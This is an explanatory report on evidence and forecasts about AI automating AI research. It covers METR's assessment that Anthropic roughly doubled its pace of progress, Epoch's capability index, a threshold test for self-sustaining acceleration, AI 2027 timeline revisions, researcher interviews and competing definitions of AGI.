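Full automation is about who does the research, so a company's figures on how much research it delegates to AI are more relevant than its code counts. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Those ratings could be too high, since Epoch AI's staff found that models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people.

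The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and did nothing else, staff could spend all their time on the remaining 74 percent, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead. It could be smaller if people have to check much of what Claude does, or if Claude mainly leads less important projects.

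In the July 2026 post that launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become dramatically more valuable in research. That is a reasonable conclusion, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to run experiments.

But a share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. It might have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, and these would mean very different things for a laboratory. The figure also measures what OpenAI puts into research, not whether the spending achieves its purpose of getting better models sooner.

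### A common scale for AI capability

To tell whether models are improving faster, researchers need a measure that stays useful as models max out individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. If models A and B took an easy test and B and C took a hard one, B's results on both tests make it possible to compare A with C.

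A point on the index is a small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15.

This makes "twice as fast" a stronger claim than it sounds. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. A rise of 30 points in a year would then be equivalent to a hundredfold increase. On a different scale, the same history could look like more or less than a doubling, as Ord's chess example showed.

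The index has sped up before. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, beginning around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed none. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the difference suggests that some of the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of tasks companies train for.

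Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, for its public and internal models. Todd guesses that the AECI gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's index does. Those tasks matter more for automating AI research, but a model could improve quickly on them while improving slowly elsewhere.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free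 use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make almost two years of its earlier progress in a year. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

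When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

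Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it cautions that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the 80 percent figure, which is an expert judgement, largely on trust.

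Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, at least in private. In its published risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

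The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the speedup

One rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also sped up once, improving about twice as fast from 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models had their only speedup, of a similar size, in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was later to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning.

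This explanation fits the smaller speedup that METR found across all developers. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI assistance now drives most of the acceleration, but METR based that view largely on evidence it could not publish. Reasoning training could also have started the acceleration in late 2025, with AI assistance keeping it going as the early gains from that training ran out.

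Another possibility is that Anthropic made one unusually large model. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz concedes that the data on Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. But METR also included internal models, and these kept improving faster than the old trend, which rules out a single jump.

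Redrawn graphs in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) show that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also matches the data well. In that case, the lasting acceleration would be real but smaller than METR's headline figure.

Extra chips for experiments could also account for some of the speedup. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He calculates that, after accounting for this extra compute, AI contributed less than half of the acceleration.

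Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. The remainder could also be attributed to AI, depending partly on the definition, because Anthropic might not have bought the chips without AI researchers to use them. But only the gain from labour is relevant to predicting what an automated laboratory could do with a fixed stock of chips.

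### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI really did double the pace of progress by adding labour alone, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
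2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, speeding up the search by a factor of two to three through labour alone requires the square of that, or four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries faster, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimates, it would need to be around tenfold.

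Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp that lets every researcher do ten days of work each day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

The result is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Step 2 assumes that extra labour produced all of the extra progress. If Tadepalli is right and research compute rose by the same factor as labour, no squaring is needed, and an uplift of two to three would be enough to explain the doubling of progress, before the allowance for harder problems. Staff self-reports have also been too high in the past.

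### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

None of these measures directly shows whether the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues worked out a test. Progress accelerates with outside inputs held fixed if

return to research × research gained per index point × 6.5 > 1

The first term, *r*, is the returns to research effort. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency roughly triples every year, and so do staff and computing power, so they set *r* at 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold, assuming better algorithms help as much as more compute does.

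With these values, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much research each point had added. They assumed no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, because studies had not clearly shown by then that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift had reached the fourfold level in Anthropic's poll by the time of Opus 4.8, each point had added about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

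Nine percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate and labour is only part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift in labour raises total effort only about 2.1-fold, or less than 5 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because *r* depends on growth rates that nobody has measured well. The first row below shows their main case. The next two use higher published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the last assumes that research effort has been growing faster because companies now use much more inference.

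| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | *r* | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the 9 percent estimate passes the test. The conclusion that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

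Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best measured input, although it would be wrong if the benefits of new algorithms depend heavily on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The growth in research effort is a rough assumption, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on the research gained per point, so they had to use the poll as a stand-in. They also expect this gain to rise as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

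### What the November finding changes

The poll dates from March, and the calculation stops at Opus 4.8, so neither covers the models of autumn 2026. Staff have since reported a twelvefold uplift, which would just reach the threshold if scores had risen by the same 16 points. But newer models score higher. If the best internal model scored ten points more than Opus 4.8, a twelvefold uplift would amount to a little under 10 percent per point, about the same as before. So even taken at face value, the newer self-reports don't clearly show that the loop has become strong enough.

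METR's finding is more useful for judging the separate stages of the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers three stages. In the first, better models add research labour. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. In the last, more research effort produces better models, and he revises his estimate of this effect only slightly upward.

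The middle stage, in which more labour adds to total research effort, depends on whether compute holds researchers back. Davidson argues that the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks must be wrong, because progress roughly doubled even though compute growth had not accelerated. This argument is much weaker if Anthropic increased its research compute, as Tadepalli suggests. Figures on research compute over time would help settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish them, among other data. Even if Anthropic did not increase its research compute, a bottleneck could still appear later, as labour keeps growing faster than the supply of chips.

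Davidson takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate by itself, which he says "could go either way".

That caution is justified because METR's estimate compares the average pace over one year with the average pace before it, so a one-time doubling would give the same result as the start of a continuing acceleration. The public data are sparse, but nostalgebraist observes that they show Anthropic's scores following a roughly straight line since the change in late 2025, steeper than the one before. A self-accelerating loop should eventually bend that line upward, but a gentle bend would be hard to see in a year of noisy scores. It would also be hard to attribute to the loop, because the company keeps adding chips and staff.

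## Forecasts and disagreements among experts

Forecasters read the evidence from AI companies very differently, but some of their apparent disagreement comes from predicting different events. Full automation of AI research, a tripled rate of progress and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

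### Three events and their probabilities

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. The experts put it at 20 percent and the superforecasters at 8 percent. The question covered only the pace of progress, not who does the research. The forecasts also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which would probably have raised them.

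In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that there was at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A person could tell the model to make a better version of itself, and it would do so without help. This forecast covers the full automation of one development cycle, but doesn't specify how long the cycle would take, what it would cost or how much better the new model would be.

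Guests on Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) discussed an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil, who helped produce the estimates of *r* for chess and other software and now works at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of what he called a software-only singularity in the next three years. He meant a feedback loop that improves AI by many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months, while the stock of chips and real-world data stays fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 percent.

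Clark's and Erdil's numbers are compatible. If AI has a 60 percent chance of building its successor unaided, and an explosion follows in a quarter of those cases, the chance of an explosion is 15 percent. Erdil would probably still reject Clark's number, because his median date for full automation is 2040. He seems to mean all work, however, and not just AI research.

### AI 2027 and its milestones

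*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion, is written as a story. It describes a year that begins with AI doing research tasks under human direction and ends with AI improving itself faster than people can follow.

The group considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and its members' medians were later, but the title led many readers to think the group was confident about the date. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event more likely to come after it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole, and another co-author, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI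 2027* (2026) that they wanted theirs to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed.

The group later built a mathematical model in which AI automates coding first and research taste second, after which an explosion may follow. Its forecasts refer to three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
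- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two definitions compare an all-AI staff with one that has no AI. A company could prefer the AI staff even if people were still better at a few important tasks, so both milestones could come before full automation of AI research. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments halted development in 2027, a missed date would not show that the model was wrong.

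### How the dates have moved

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, those dates had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shift mainly to METR's time horizons growing faster than expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He now thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a human one year, instead of three. If time horizons double every four months, as he assumes, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

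Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so in August the AI Futures Project switched its main method to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. The table shows how the resulting date depends on the present uplift and the doubling time.

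| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

The 3.6 months in the second row comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range the group took from METR's repeated developer trial. The ten-month doubling time is only an illustration. A large error in today's uplift moves the date by a year, while a factor-of-two error in its growth moves the date by almost two years.

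The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR had reported that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the doubling. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

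All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
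| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can produce an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The six methods give fairly similar dates, but most of them depend on the same year or so of data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The February date is the least convincing because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's finding, and these combine assumptions that the group had considered unlikely. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the model's dates became later.

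The estimate of 1.7 for AI's part is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3, in which case AI's part would be about 1.2. If extra computing power accounts for more than half of the doubling, as Tadepalli argues, AI labour's part is closer to 1.4.

### How well the earlier forecasts did

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving, on average, about 65 percent as fast as in the story. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this average relied largely on benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, progress in uplift, which matters most for recursive self-improvement, was only 17 percent of what was predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the level in the story.

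By August the overall figure was 70 to 90 percent. Uplift, meaning AI's effect on the pace of progress, still lagged, and the story's account of China looked wrong, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that uplift, which had seemed far behind the story in spring, was five months ahead of it. Some of that change was real, but some reflects how poorly people outside the companies could measure uplift.

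Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for a model's errors. In 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland distrusted it and chose 2030. In August 2026, 2030 still looked more accurate to him. Three months later he expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

Forecasters who expect slower progress have also shortened their timelines. Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can do in around 2045. His 2040 median for full automation is about five years earlier, if he means roughly the same thing by both. In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, he also said that some of his 2023 predictions had been too conservative, notably about mathematics.

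Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report because they ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### What AI researchers say in interviews

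Professional forecasters make most of these predictions, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field and colleagues asked the researchers how AI would speed up AI research, whether the gains would feed back on themselves, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what evidence would change their minds. They also asked about risks, regulation and whether companies would release models that could do AI research.

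Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data.

The study's definition of an intelligence explosion makes the answers harder to interpret. It describes AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each generation of AI took less time to build than the last, growth would usually be faster than exponential, so people who accepted the definition might have had different rates of growth in mind.

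Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas those are. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

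The researchers gave several explanations for the split. Those inside the companies had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. They also said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, while one academic said colleagues who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies want to impress investors, and some lab staff acknowledged that believers are more likely to join the companies. Company staff have better information but also stronger reasons to be optimistic, so their confidence is hard to weigh.

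The sample can't show how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the team found ten of those 25 through referrals and professional contacts. They also used Claude to sort the researchers' positions into categories.

The answers about evidence have held up better. Models have met the milestones for carrying out research sooner than those for coming up with ideas. One company researcher was watching for a 40-hour time horizon, which was then perhaps five doublings away. The researcher assumed a doubling time of four months, which would put the milestone around April 2027, but METR's trend suggests that the best models may already have reached it. The doctoral student wanted to see an AI propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Published tests have not shown anything similar.

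### What the main positions depend on

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion is plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, for governments to prepare now, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They give no probability for one. They write that AI had not raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Some tentative extrapolations, they write, suggest that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

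The paper's case depends on whether automated labour can overcome diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs, but it doesn't require this to be likely. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent could agree with the paper about preparation, as could a sceptic like Thorstad, because preparing for an event takes less evidence than expecting it. Senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the paper with many others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so concern about an intelligence explosion extends beyond AI companies.

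Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because more compute and data can't produce a great researcher's judgement, or because chips and energy run short. In the second, efficiency gains compound while people still set research directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and people mostly oversee and check the work. The pace then depends on computing power and on new ways to use it efficiently.

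Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. That is weak evidence about the judgement needed to choose research goals, for which it has published no score. It believes the evidence favors the second future. Clark co-wrote that assessment a month after he estimated at least a 60 percent chance that an AI would train its successor by the end of 2028. The two statements are consistent if the second future is a stage that may last only two or three years.

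Anthropic also argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each person would direct far more work. That would make research faster, but Amdahl's law would cap the gain if people always had to set the directions.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls the process "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models have become central to building better models, but expects friction to use up much of each gain. As in Burtsev's model, the outcome then depends on how much of each improvement survives and how much harder the next one is.

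Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus mostly on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They call AI a transformative technology and take its use in AI research seriously, but expect its effects on society to be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They reject the view that superintelligence would remove all such bottlenecks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

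An explosion in AI capability would not refute their main claim. Anthropic partly agrees, noting that however intelligent AI becomes, learning what a drug does over decades of use will still take decades, and elections can't be held sooner than a constitution allows. The disagreement is over how much of the economy faces similar delays. Software firms can adopt a new model within days, but hospitals and courts may take years.

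Erdil questions how important research itself is. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's value would come from broad automation of ordinary work rather than from automating research. In their view, an AI that could do everything a researcher does would need such a wide range of abilities that it could already do much of the economy's other work. Progress would then come largely from the revenue, chips and data that broad use brings in. The two later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs.

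Erdil's position depends on whether AI research is unusually easy to automate. Chan and colleagues think it may be, because the work is digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies know it better than any other job. If they are right, AI research could be automated long before most office work. Erdil's position also requires that software can't improve very far without more chips and real-world data.

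### Predictions that the next two years will test

The AI Futures Project has made the boldest prediction. If no company has come close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the November revision will look like an overreaction to one report. Clark's prediction has the same deadline and a clearer test, which is to give a model the necessary chips, tell it to build a better version of itself, and see whether anyone has to step in. Lambert's view suggests that people would still have to step in often.

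The pace of improvement could distinguish a lasting feedback loop from a one-time gain. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index and now gain 30. If the new pace holds, they will gain 60 points in two years, which fits Anthropic's second future or Lambert's view. If the pace doubles again after a year, they will gain 90, and an explosion becomes much more plausible, unless the company has also been buying chips faster. Outsiders may not see such a speedup in time. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

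Open-ended work can test whether the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is real. If models will acquire judgement as they have other abilities, as Anthropic suggests, they should soon meet the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff, which none of them met in November 2026. If they reach top scores on another round of benchmarks and still fall short of that standard, the gap is real and automated laboratories will keep needing people.

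Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil and Barnett will look right about the order of events if AI can do most office work while AI companies still depend on human researchers, but they will have been wrong if AI takes over AI research first.

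## Artificial general intelligence as a milestone

For most of the past decade, companies and forecasters asked when AI would match people across most intellectual work, a milestone called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question seemed clear while AI was far from that goal. Once models surpassed people at some kinds of work but still failed at others, the answer depended on which definition of AGI was used, because definitions differ in their criteria.

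### What AGI was for

According to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 to mean systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. In the early 2000s, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss used it to name a research goal, a system that could learn to do any cognitive task a competent person can do.

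Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". He and his colleagues expected machines to surpass human ability, and he calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

OpenAI turned AGI from a research goal into a company mission. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so someone would have to judge whether AGI was likely within that time.

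AGI also gave people a date to predict. Goldman lists several predictions from around the start of 2025. Elon Musk had said AGI might come in 2025 or 2026, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt expected it in three to five years, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. These predictions can be compared only if all three men meant the same thing by AGI.

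### The clause in the Microsoft contract

A vague goal is a bigger problem in a contract than in a mission statement. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Goldman reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board would declare when that had happened, so OpenAI could decide when Microsoft's rights ended. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pushing to remove the clause.

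In 2023 the companies agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A court could assess this more easily than human-level intelligence, but profit is not a measure of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. A general AI could also fall short of the figure if competitors sold equally good systems and drove prices down.

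The next version, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October, required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. It also made the verdict matter less, because Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. Verification would still end the exclusivity of those rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

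In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they replaced it with calendar dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

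### What the definitions count

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work that people pay for. It doesn't specify whether this includes physical work, which makes a large difference for a system that exists only as software.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates a system's performance against that of skilled adults and, separately, the range of tasks it can do. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the top 10 percent, a "virtuoso" the top 1 percent, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To receive a given rating, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Musser explains that the two dimensions need separating because pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

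Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure mental abilities by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten domains worth 10 points each, including mathematics, reasoning, vision, hearing, speed and the ability to store new memories. AGI requires all 100 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

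GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. It earned all 10 points in mathematics but 4 in vision, and none for storing new memories. The mathematics tests go only as far as calculus, so they don't measure whether a model can prove new theorems. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but that work would not earn it a higher mathematics score than GPT-5's.

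Suppose a system can prove theorems no mathematician can prove and does most other mental work at least as well as a skilled adult. It still fails at simple visual tasks, such as counting the people in a photograph or recognising a rotated shape. It gets full marks in nine of the ten domains and, like GPT-5, 4 points for vision.

| Definition | What it counts | Is this system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
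| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Yes, if it outperforms people at most office work and physical work doesn't count |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Performance against skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Yes, at least at the "competent" level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities, each at the level of a well-educated adult | No, it scores 94 percent |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement of 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Yes, if customers will pay enough |

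A different system could get the opposite results. If an AI matched a well-educated adult in all ten domains but was better in none, Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI. It might still fail OpenAI's test, because it would have to outperform the people who do most paid work, who generally have training and experience in their particular jobs.

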